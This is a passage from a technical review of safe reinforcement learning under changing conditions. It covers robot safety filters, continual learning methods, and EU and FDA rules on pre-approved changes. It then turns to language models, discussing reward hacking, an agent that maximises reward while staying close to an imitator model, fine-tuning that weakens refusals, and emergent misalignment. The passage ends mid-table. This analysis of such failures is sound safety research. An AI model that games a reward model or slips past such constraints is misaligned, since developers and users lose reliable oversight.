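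These reductions were measured, but they are not guaranteed. The paper's theorem concerns the gain in reward, and it assumes that the recovery policy usually chooses safe actions. The method also depends on foreseeing failures. For the real tasks, operators steered the robot by hand into the failures they expected, so the world model has little basis for predicting other kinds.

The paper also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with standard cost-limit methods, which did very badly. On one pushing task, a multiplier method scored 421, while Failure-Aware RL scored 4,594. The result supports separating safety from learning, but the multiplier method had no repair like Marvel's, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage.

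### Choosing between an old policy and a new one

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) offers softer protection. The system keeps the pretrained policy frozen and trains a new one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the system scores each action by subtracting its estimated cost from its estimated reward, after scaling both to comparable ranges. It then picks one at random, favoring the higher score. At a temperature of 0.1, actions with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have 88% and 12% chances of being picked. No threshold triggers an intervention, so the system can still pick the riskier action.

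Fine-tuning lowered the cost in all five simulated navigation tasks, for example from 9.5 to 2.1 in one and from 18.1 to 0.1 in another. The final cost averaged 0.54 per episode, compared with 1.01 for a similar safe method and 171 for one that ignored cost. That last method earned about 25% more reward.

In the real-world tests, a robot arm had to reach a target past obstacles it had never encountered. In the first task, it collided in 50% of trials before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards, and its success rate rose from 40% to 65%. In the third task, the collision rate fell from 60% to 40% and then 20%. The paper describes the arm as completing these tasks safely, which is generous given that it still collided in one trial in five after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a rate of 20%, or 4 collisions, is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 44%.

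The paper also found that training on mostly safe records made the final policy too aggressive, while training on mostly unsafe ones made it too timid. Marvel, by contrast, found that mostly safe records kept a policy timid. This may be because Marvel's offline method explicitly raises the cost of unfamiliar actions, while a world model trained on few examples of harm predicts little of it.

### Shields that adapt to changed dynamics

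None of these filters updates its rule or safety model for a particular site as the robot works. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed one that does, for robots whose friction, mass or gravity may differ from one episode to the next. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that a network has learned in advance:

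predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

The functions g stay fixed. The weights b come from a quick calculation on recent movements, so the prediction can change within an episode without retraining.

The shield does nothing while the robot is far enough from any hazard. When the robot comes close, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. It then subtracts a margin for error, which depends on how wrong recent predictions have been, from the predicted distance to the hazard. If any actions still look safe, the robot takes one of the best. Otherwise, it takes the least bad action. In tests, the robot was close enough to trigger this check on 7% to 29% of steps.

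If the margin covers the true error with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

where ε̄ allows for steps on which no safe action is available. With δ at 2%, as in the experiments, and ε̄ at 5%, the bound is 6.9%. Even if a safe action always exists, the bound still permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. A long-run average also says nothing about when those steps occur, so any number of them could come in the first minutes after a change.

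In simulation, the shield worked well in conditions outside the range of its training data. Each physical parameter ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, while the tests used values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5 and added extra obstacles. Combined with a training penalty on risky actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods were given the true parameters and the shield had to infer them. Its designers still warn of "false confidence" when the training data poorly cover extreme conditions.

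### When the change invalidates the filter

A correct filter protects against any policy, but it may not stay correct when conditions change, even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose a filter makes the parcel robot brake 0.5 metres from the edge of the loading dock. At 2 metres per second on dry paving, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the robot stops in 0.34 metres. In mud, with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs 1.02 metres and goes over the edge. *LBA-CBF* (2026) makes the same point about sudden gusts, unknown loads and changes in tyre grip, which undermine a filter when the robot needs it most.

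Fine-tuning can also undermine a learned filter by changing the policy. Failure-Aware RL's simulated failure data come from the pretrained policy with random noise added, so they match the mistakes that policy was likely to make early on. After much fine-tuning, the policy may reach situations that the world model's training data barely cover. A filter is guaranteed to work however the policy changes only if it is correct in every state.

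Better filters check further into the future, because an action that is safe now can still leave too little room to stop. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) checks whether a four-legged robot could still brake to a halt without a collision. Its filter tests 120 directions at 20 future moments, or 2,400 conditions, and changes the command as little as it can to satisfy them all. The paper proves that this keeps the robot safe in a simplified model of its motion, but the proof doesn't cover slipping feet or faulty sensors, which the model leaves out. On two real courses, the robot succeeded in 73% and 77% of runs.

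One option is to design the filter for the worst conditions. The robot would then brake a little over a metre from every edge in all weather, and might be unable to reach the dock. Another is to update the filter from data. Some filters narrow down the possible dynamics as data arrive, but *LBA-CBF* points out that the standard version never widens the range, so it can't recover from a later change. The paper's own filter keeps a set of candidate models and compares their prediction errors over a window of recent steps. Observations from before a change stop affecting the comparison once they fall outside the window.

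Recalibration takes time, and it works only if the set includes a model close to the new conditions. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and the window holds 20, the old data take two seconds to drop out, and at full speed the robot covers 4 metres in that time. Recalibration is therefore most useful when the robot first meets the change well away from danger. An operator could arrange this by having the robot brake hard each morning in the middle of the yard, where a long slide does no damage.

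Sometimes the definition of harm changes while the dynamics stay the same, as when the site manager closes an area to robots. The filter in *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the outcome to avoid, and an operator can replace that image while the system runs. In tests with a robot sweeping chocolates across a table, the filter intervened only when the chocolates came near the region shown in the image. Such a filter can follow a new rule once someone notices that the rule is needed.

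### What a filter can hide

A filter that works well can also hide the fact that a policy is getting worse. Suppose the filter misses one unsafe proposal in 100. If fine-tuning raises the share of unsafe proposals from 1% to 20%, the share of unsafe actions rises only from 0.01% to 0.2%, which a short trial could easily miss. If mud then causes the filter to miss half of the unsafe proposals, the original policy would act unsafely on 0.5% of steps and the fine-tuned one on 10%.

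RLPD-GX's design makes this kind of decline possible. Its learner trains only on actions that the guardian has corrected, so its training data include no outcomes of forbidden actions. The critic has to extrapolate the value of those actions, and if its estimate is too high, the policy will keep proposing them.

The operator can detect the problem by recording what the policy proposes before the filter changes it, and should keep doing so for as long as the policy is changing. Cai and colleagues kept such a record during the first 20,000 steps of some experiments and found that the rate of forbidden proposals fell as the policy learned. Counting how often a filter switches on can be a poor substitute. The adaptive shield's trigger, for instance, measures only how close the robot is to a hazard, so a safe policy in a narrow passage will trigger it constantly. The record of proposals will be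 wrong if the filter's model is wrong, because the same model decides which proposals count as unsafe.

Developers can also train the policy to rely less on the filter. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues do this with a training penalty, and combining the penalty with the shield was safer than using either alone. Cinun and Hu let the policy learn from exactly how the filter alters its commands. When they replaced this signal with a crude approximation, success in the most unfamiliar simulated environment dropped from 61.4% to 6.2%. But a policy trained with one filter may depend on it, so operators should retest the two together after recalibrating the filter.

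*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) limits what can change. Its policy takes a target return as an input. After deployment, the trained network stays fixed, and the system cautiously adjusts only a small set of parameters. The operator then has far fewer possible policies to check than with unrestricted fine-tuning. The policy also has less room to adapt, because adjusting a few parameters can't produce a new route if the policy learned from records of the slow one.

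## Can a policy learn a new environment and stay safe in the old one?

A robot that has adapted to a new environment may still need its guarantee for the original one, because the old conditions can return, as when mud dries, building work ends or winter comes round again. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rover on Mars, which should not have to relearn how to drive on a type of ground it has already crossed.

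Forgetting can also be dangerous. Suppose contractors put up a temporary barrier along the edge of the parcel robot's loading dock. The robot used to keep well away from the edge, but fine-tuning with the barrier up teaches it to drive past at speed because parcels arrive sooner. When the contractors take the barrier down, the robot goes over the edge. Its behaviour was safe throughout fine-tuning, so tests in the new environment would not have revealed the problem.

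Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training that improves its behaviour in one can ruin it in another. The simplest protection is to store a copy of the old policy and reload it when the old conditions return. That works if someone tells the robot about the change. If the robot has to detect the change from late parcels, it may need dozens of trips, and it could fall off the dock on the first. A single policy that is safe in both environments doesn't need to be told which one it is in.

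### Penalising changes to important parameters

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, is a common defence against forgetting. It adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss on the new task + the sum, over all parameters i, of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the original task, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance. To estimate it, the developer runs the original policy, calculates how strongly a small change in the parameter would affect the log probability of each chosen action, and averages the squares of these effects. If one parameter is 100 times as important as another, moving it a tenth as far incurs the same penalty.

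This penalty is a weak safeguard against accidents, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. The importance estimates also come only from states that the original policy visits. A cautious robot rarely goes near the edge of the dock, so parameters that matter only there get low importance estimates, and training can change them with little penalty.

### A box of safe policies

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. The method starts with a list of unsafe actions in the original environment. An action is unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The developer can generate the list without knowing the transition probabilities, using a rule such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe". SafeAdapt then collects every state with at least one unsafe action, including states the policy never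 visits.

The second step gives each network parameter a range around its current value. Together, these ranges form a box, and the method looks for the largest box in which every policy takes a safe action in every listed state. Suppose a network has only two parameters, its scores for braking and for driving on at the edge of the dock. Braking scores 3, driving on scores 1, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. If each score can change by up to 0.9, braking always scores at least 2.1 and driving on at most 1.9, so every policy in this box brakes.

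In a real network, each score depends on thousands of parameters. SafeAdapt uses interval bound propagation, which carries the parameter ranges through the network one layer at a time to calculate the lowest and highest score each action could have. The calculated range always contains the true one, so a box that passes the check is safe. But the calculated ranges become looser with each layer, so the method may produce a smaller box than necessary.

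To search for the box, the method also needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters. It converts the scores into probabilities and requires, in every listed state,

total probability of the safe actions > M / (1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe action, the safe ones must have a total probability above 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so the top-ranked action is safe. The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Safe actions with probabilities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 fail the test with a total of 0.72, although the unsafe action, at 0.28, is not the top choice.

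In the third step, the developer trains the policy on the new task with any standard gradient method and clips the parameters after each update. If an update raises the score for driving on from 1 to 2.5, clipping brings it back to 1.9. Anisimov and colleagues prove that the policy's top-ranked action in the original environment stays safe after any number of updates, because their certificate, unlike an ordinary one, covers every policy in the box. The guarantee holds with certainty if the list of unsafe actions is complete.

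### Results on a frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The holes in the new lake were in different places from those in the original. The table shows results on a four-by-four grid, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Method | Original lake: safe | Original lake: reached goal | New lake: reached goal |
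|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unconstrained fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After unconstrained fine-tuning, the policies still chose safely in 88% of the original lake's dangerous states, but mistakes in the other 12% made nine runs in ten end in a hole. In a second game, where the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, policies fine-tuned the same way chose safely in 93% of dangerous states and never picked up a poisoned apple in the original layout. The share of safe states was similar in the two games, so the outcomes differed because of whether the mistakes lay on the agent's path. Mistakes off the path can go unnoticed until something pushes the agent into those states.

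SafeAdapt keeps a policy safe in the old environment, but the policy may perform worse there. In the apple game, its reward in the original layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unconstrained fine-tuning. A parcel robot could still avoid the dock's edge but deliver half as many parcels. SafeAdapt would also not preserve any guarantee of a minimum return from pessimistic training.

Anisimov and colleagues also tried three sizes of lake with a different pattern of holes. SafeAdapt was safe on the original lake in every run. Unconstrained fine-tuning was never safe there, and EWC was safe in at most 30% of runs. On the largest lake, an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt reached the new goal in 88% of runs, while the other two methods always reached it. The box may have excluded some good policies, but the network and training settings, which were the same for all three sizes, may also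 have suited the largest lake less well.

### What the box leaves out

SafeAdapt doesn't guarantee safety in the new environment. The list of unsafe actions applies only to the original one, so an agent on the new lake can fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. The proof also covers only the policy's top-ranked action. The policy picks actions partly at random during fine-tuning, so it could take an unsafe one even if the original conditions came back then.

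The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that does well in either environment. In the two-score example, scores of 6 and 2.5 would also make the robot brake, but they lie outside the box. While the barrier protects the edge of the dock, the robot could drive past the edge quickly and safely, but every policy in the box still brakes and loses time on every trip in case the barrier comes down.

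A worse problem arises if the robot can't tell the two environments apart. Suppose turning right was the only safe action at one junction, and a contractor has now dug a trench there on the right. If the robot's sensors don't show the trench, every policy in the box turns right and drives into it. The Frozen Lake experiment avoids such conflicts by telling the agent which lake it is on, but an operator with that information could keep two policies and switch between them. The agent in the apple game has no such label but can see where the poisoned apples are, so neither game tests a change that the agent can't observe.

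The method also applies only to problems with a finite number of states and actions, because the list must cover every dangerous state. For a real parcel robot, the developer would have to divide the site into small squares and the robot's speed into steps, then label every combination. Every dangerous state must have at least one safe action, and the original policy must already meet the probability condition in each of these states. To meet that condition, Anisimov and colleagues gave their policies extra safety training before computing the box.

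### Robots that lose their legs

Coursey and colleagues tested how well existing methods work on larger problems, where no one can list every dangerous state. They used two simulated running robots, one with two legs and one with four, and a robot arm. The running robots had to stay below a speed limit. After every million time steps they lost legs or got them back, and each form of damage occurred twice. The arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping a coffee mug in its way.

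These tests use soft limits, so a violation adds to the cost but doesn't end the episode. The algorithms also received a signal when the task changed, which EWC needs to store its old parameters. All the policies learned online from the start, so the tests show how well safe behaviour persists after a change, but not whether pessimistic training on old records would have helped.

Coursey and colleagues compared standard methods with one of their own, Safe EWC, which applies EWC's penalty and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table gives the average reward or success rate at the end of each task, with the total cost in brackets. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) combines a trust region with a cost limit.

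| Method | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2,079 (7,368) | 3,282 (9,181) | 89% (112,210) |
| EWC | 2,037 (6,423) | 3,645 (11,062) | 88% (130,253) |
| CPO | 1,536 (496) | 2,709 (886) | 85% (68,818) |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 (393) | 2,690 (312) | 14% (25,014) |

EWC alone did little for safety, and on two of the three robots its cost was higher than with no protection. It preserves whatever the policy has learned, including unsafe behavior such as running too fast. CPO kept costs far lower but forgot more. When the two-legged robot returned to an earlier condition, CPO had lost the equivalent of 59% of the reward it had gained by training there, compared with 18% for Safe EWC.

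The most worrying result for an operator is that violations rose whenever the task changed, although the limits stayed the same. Coursey and colleagues saw this in every method whose costs they plotted during training. CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button. Having met the limit on that task before did not keep the arm safe the second time. Safe EWC avoided the jump at these switches, but it also completed few of the tasks, so it may have avoided accidents such as knocking over a mug because the arm barely moved.

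The size of Safe EWC's penalty may explain why it succeeded so rarely. The running robots incur a cost of 1 for each step over the speed limit, which subtracts 5 from the reward. The arm's cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying flat subtracts 450 at every step. With the same multiplier, the arm's penalty is up to 90 times as large as the running robots', which may teach the arm to avoid its task. Adjusting the multiplier to the measured cost does not necessarily solve the problem. CPPO-PID does this and had the lowest cost on the arm, at 18,057, but succeeded only 1% of the time.

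With five random seeds per method, the differences in cost on the arm are uncertain. The standard deviation of cost across all seeds and tasks was about 92,000 for CPO and 23,000 for Safe EWC. The difference in success rate is much clearer, because the averages were 71 percentage points apart and both methods had a standard deviation of 24 points.

Coursey and colleagues also tried two variations. One reduced the importance of parameters behind costly actions, to make unsafe behaviour easier to forget. On the four-legged robot, the cost was 11,209, slightly more than with ordinary EWC. Making unsafe behaviour easier to forget doesn't help if the reward still favours it. The other variation added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its results match those of ordinary EWC to every reported digit. That would happen if the recorded costs entered the loss as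 fixed numbers, because training follows the slope of the loss, which a constant doesn't change.

Since the researchers announced every change, an operator in the same position could store one policy per condition and switch between them. But a shared policy can reuse what it has learned. The four-legged robot learned to run with missing legs more efficiently because it had first learned to run with all of them. CPPO-PID has no mechanism for remembering, yet on the two-legged robot it forgot no more than EWC did. Coursey and colleagues therefore leave open when an operator needs a special method for continual learning rather than an ordinary safe one.

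### Tightening the limits before a change

If violations rise at each change, a system could become more careful shortly beforehand. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, presents a method called LILAC+ that does this. It forecasts how conditions will change and calculates

ρ = speed of adaptation required / speed of adaptation available

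The required speed is the size of the forecast change divided by the number of steps until it happens. The method estimates the available speed from the largest recent change that the system handled without an emergency action. If there is no such evidence, it assumes a low value. When ρ is above 1, the system may not be able to adapt in time, so LILAC+ tightens its safety limits. For example, a parcel robot that expects rain to turn the yard to mud within the hour could start keeping further from the dock while the ground is still dry.

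LILAC+ also has a budget for harm, which it spreads over the remaining steps:

harm allowed per step = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × 1 / (1 + αR + β × max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted level of risk, and α and β set how strongly the method reacts. If R = 0, ρ = 1.5 and β = 2, the method halves the allowance per step. A safety filter then replaces any action that would exceed the current limits.

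Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, where traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise varied. Under the strongest changes, a car with no safety limits averaged 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed limits reduced violations by 97%, to 4.8, and lowered the reward to 119. Compared with fixed limits, LILAC+ reduced violations by a further two thirds, to 1.6, and the reward by a further 8%, to 110.

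These results are likely to be better than a real car could achieve, because the system read the current conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. The forecasts are based on counts of past changes and lean towards conditions staying the same, so the method is unlikely to predict a change that has never happened, such as the first time a contractor closes a gate. The safety guarantee requires accurate forecasts and at least one safe action at every step, and Tomashevskiy doesn't claim safety without both. LILAC+ makes the transition to a new environment safer, but it doesn't preserve behaviour from earlier ones, so the operator would still need another method to prevent forgetting.

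### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a system that will keep learning, because they assess one version and the developer wants to release others. Requiring a new approval for every update would make updates slow and expensive, but an approval that covered any future version would mean very little. Both the European Union and the United States let the developer specify a range of changes in advance and have it assessed with the original system.

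Under *Article 43*(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes. A system does need a new assessment after a change of intended purpose, or after a change of operating system that may affect compliance.

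A provider therefore needs evidence of what will change, and how that will affect performance, before the system starts to learn. Article 43(4) doesn't prescribe a test for each later version. A robot that could learn any policy would struggle to qualify, since its provider could not describe the changes beforehand. A box like SafeAdapt's would be easier to document, although it covers only one kind of harm. The European Union issued a further regulation on its AI rules in 2026, so providers need to check the amended text for the current wording and the dates when the high-risk rules start to apply.

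The US rules for medical devices come with much more detailed guidance. In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. The final version, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same basic structure.

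Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer has to set the pass mark and choose the statistical tests in advance, and keep the test data separate from the training data. The test data should generally come from different sites, such as other hospitals. If a new version fails because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that version.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose a patient monitor detects 95% of emergencies, and each version is allowed to detect up to one percentage point less than the last. After five updates, the monitor could detect only 90%. If the same margin also applies to the comparison with the original, detection can't fall below 94%.

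One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software for patients with a particular condition and adapt it to individual hospitals. In one version, the manufacturer collects the new data but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The plan included the change, but the manufacturer needs a new application because it didn't follow the approved method. In another example, retraining gives a patient monitor the unexpected ability to predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

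The guidance also covers devices that update automatically. The FDA will consider plans for them and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the updates can go. It expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each change, and asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. Although the guidance isn't binding, manufacturers must follow an approved plan. If they depart from it, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized.

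SafeAdapt checks every policy in its box before any update takes place. The FDA approves a procedure, and the manufacturer then tests each version. Testing works for large networks and continuous measurements, which SafeAdapt can't yet handle, but it can find only failures that occur on the test data. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how newer data will complement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients and standards of care. If newer data replace the old entirely, a device could pass every test and still have lost the ability to treat kinds of patients missing from the newer data. Suppose a hospital closes its children's ward for two years and the ventilator software is retrained on adults alone. Comparing it with the original device won't reveal any decline in how well the software treats children unless the manufacturer has kept some children's cases for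 testing.

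## Does conservative training make a language model safer to adapt?

Developers of language models also want old safeguards to survive new training. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then train it further to write code or solve maths problems. The usual precaution is to keep the model close to a reference model, which serves as the baseline policy. The reference is typically a copy from before the new training. Whether this makes later changes safer depends on how good the reference is and how "close" is defined.

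### A penalty on distance from the reference

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of one. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, write a typical training objective as

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's responses. A higher β makes training more conservative. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference's probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 1 point higher, the best policy gives that response a probability of 73% at β = 1 and over 99.99% at β = 0.1.

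The reward often comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between responses. A policy can earn high rewards by exploiting the network's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. The argument for the penalty is that reward models are least reliable on unusual responses, which a policy close to the reference rarely gives. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out that KL divergence is especially good at keeping rare responses rare. If the reference gives a harmful response one time in a million, raising its probability to 10% requires a divergence of about 1.1, and making it certain requires 13.8. If the reference never gives the response, a policy with finite divergence never gives it either.

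This protection can fail if the reward model greatly overrates a few responses. Suppose it overrates one response in a million by a million points. A policy that gives this response once in 1,000 times gains 1,000 points on average at a divergence of only 0.006, and the rest of its responses are no better than before. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that such policies exist when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, which means huge errors are not rare enough. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty can work, but they warn that errors in future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed.

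### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative training made reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on a fixed dataset of pairs of responses, one preferable to the other. The training method has its own β, which they set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for the three versions. They then tuned each version online on school maths problems. The reward was the average score from three smaller reward models, and they separately measured how many answers were correct.

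To measure damage, Sahoo and colleagues divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second result from the first, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The damage score was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Their explanation is that conservative training narrows the range of responses, that the reward models disagree more about responses in this range, and that online tuning exploits the disagreement.

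The evidence for this is weak. Three scores would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ranking alone can't justify the paper's claim of p < 0.05. The paper reports one score per setting without error bars, although its appendix specifies at least three random seeds for reproducing the work. Its recommended β of about 1.08 comes from a curve with three adjustable parameters, which, as the paper notes, fits three points exactly by construction.

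Sahoo and colleagues also made the online penalty proportional to the offline β, so at the same divergence the most conservative version faced a penalty 7.7 times as strong as the least conservative one did. They would have had to vary the two settings separately to find out whether offline caution caused the damage.

The damage scores may not be comparable. The gap for the least conservative version reached about −3 million, which suggests that its measured accuracy started at or near 0. The formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a rise in accuracy from 0 to 36% would produce a gap of that size. A negative gap means that accuracy grew proportionally more than the reward, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The gaps were mostly negative, and the damage score ignores negative gaps, so this version may have scored low for reasons unrelated to hacking.

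The measurements don't fit the proposed mechanism well either. Entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions before online tuning. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain a damage score nearly five times as high. Disagreement among the reward models rose mostly between the first two settings (from 1.80 to 2.03, then to 2.09), but most of the extra damage came between the last two.

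According to the paper's theory, entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the formula for the best policy gives the better response a probability of 96% at β = 0.310 and 60% at β = 2.379, so the more conservative policy is more varied. But the proof leaves out the reference model's probabilities, and a low β can make the choices more varied if that model strongly favours the worse response.

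Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more settings, model families and tasks. Until those are done, the paper justifies testing the assumption that offline caution carries over to online tuning, but not training less cautiously.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers would like the model to stay close to people they trust, but Cohen and colleagues object that the reference is only a learned imitation of people. Training pushes the imitator to give reasonable probability to whatever people do, but pushes it much less to rule out what they never do. Suppose a support worker never insults customers, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. The worker's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the worker.

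The problem is worst in new situations, where the imitator has no data to rule anything out. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator, whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that might explain people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then switches to maximising reward. Past data can't separate the two, so if the switch adds Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.

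Once a simple event happens for the first time, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^-Δ to maximising reward, where Δ is the length in bits of the switch to that behaviour. An agent can then maximise reward indefinitely with a total divergence from the imitator of no more than Δ ln 2, which is about 14 for a switch of 20 bits. More training data would help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that using them up takes extraordinarily long. Models that contain such a switch make Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent more careful, but the imitator averages over them, which lets an agent seek reward while staying close to the imitator.

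In an experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the open model Mixtral to play a student and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, but its divergence from the original Mixtral over the whole conversation had to stay within a limit. An agent trained with a limit of 20 learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring program gave each one 0.5 out of 1. An agent trained with a limit of 10 was silent less consistently. Both agents used much of their limit on the first few silent turns. Later silent turns added little divergence because the original Mixtral was by then likely to continue the pattern.

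A divergence of 10 is enough to make a behaviour certain if the original model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent for a whole conversation even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. A language model comparing pairs of conversations chose the original Mixtral over the limit-20 teacher 89% of the time and over the limit-10 teacher 85% of the time. Silence was no less common when conversations were made longer, even though the same total limit allowed less divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

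Nobody can compute the ideal imitator, and a silent teacher is only a nuisance. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily get an imitator to switch to simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't test whether a more capable agent would use this to escape control.

Cohen and colleagues address this problem by making the imitator pessimistic. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If three such models assign an insult probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0, the pessimistic imitator assigns it 0. Its probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Cohen and colleagues had no practical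 way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

### Does further training weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, on school maths, film-review sentiment or code, and found that attempts to elicit harmful answers then succeeded more often on both. Filtering the data only partly solves the problem. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters can catch openly harmful examples but tend to miss benign ones that weaken refusals.

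Early tests may miss the damage as well. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes conditions under which training on an unrelated task barely affects safety at first but inevitably harms it later, even if the model stays within a trust region. Under these conditions, the harm early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grew at exactly that rate, the harm a tenth of the way through this early phase would be one ten-thousandth of the harm at the end of the phase.

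The training method also matters. Cho and colleagues compared six models that learned maths or code by trial and error, with automatic checks on their answers, and two that learned to imitate worked solutions. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after trial and error and rose by 25 after imitation. But the averages include models with little safety training to lose, such as one that gave harmful answers to 63% of requests in the largest test before tuning. In the same test, the largest model trained by trial and error, which did have safety training, gave harmful answers to 9.9% of requests before tuning and 15.7% after.

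These results are not good evidence for the divergence penalty. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with a β of 0.001 or less and never varied it for a given model. At β = 0.001, the formula for the best policy allows the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one to grow by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty barely restricts the policy.

Trial and error may protect a model even without a penalty, because the model learns from responses it was already likely to give. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that trial and error without a penalty preserved old skills better than imitation. Divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation.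 *RL's Razor* tested general skills, so its result doesn't show that low divergence preserves refusals.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the penalty's effect on safety. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful legal advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The paper also tested whether the penalty interfered with harmless learning, by teaching the model arithmetic with the meanings of the usual symbols swapped. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters, mostly from single runs.

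| Training | Misaligned answers after bad legal advice | Correct, normal arithmetic | Correct, swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.3% | 37.0% | 30.0–37.7% |
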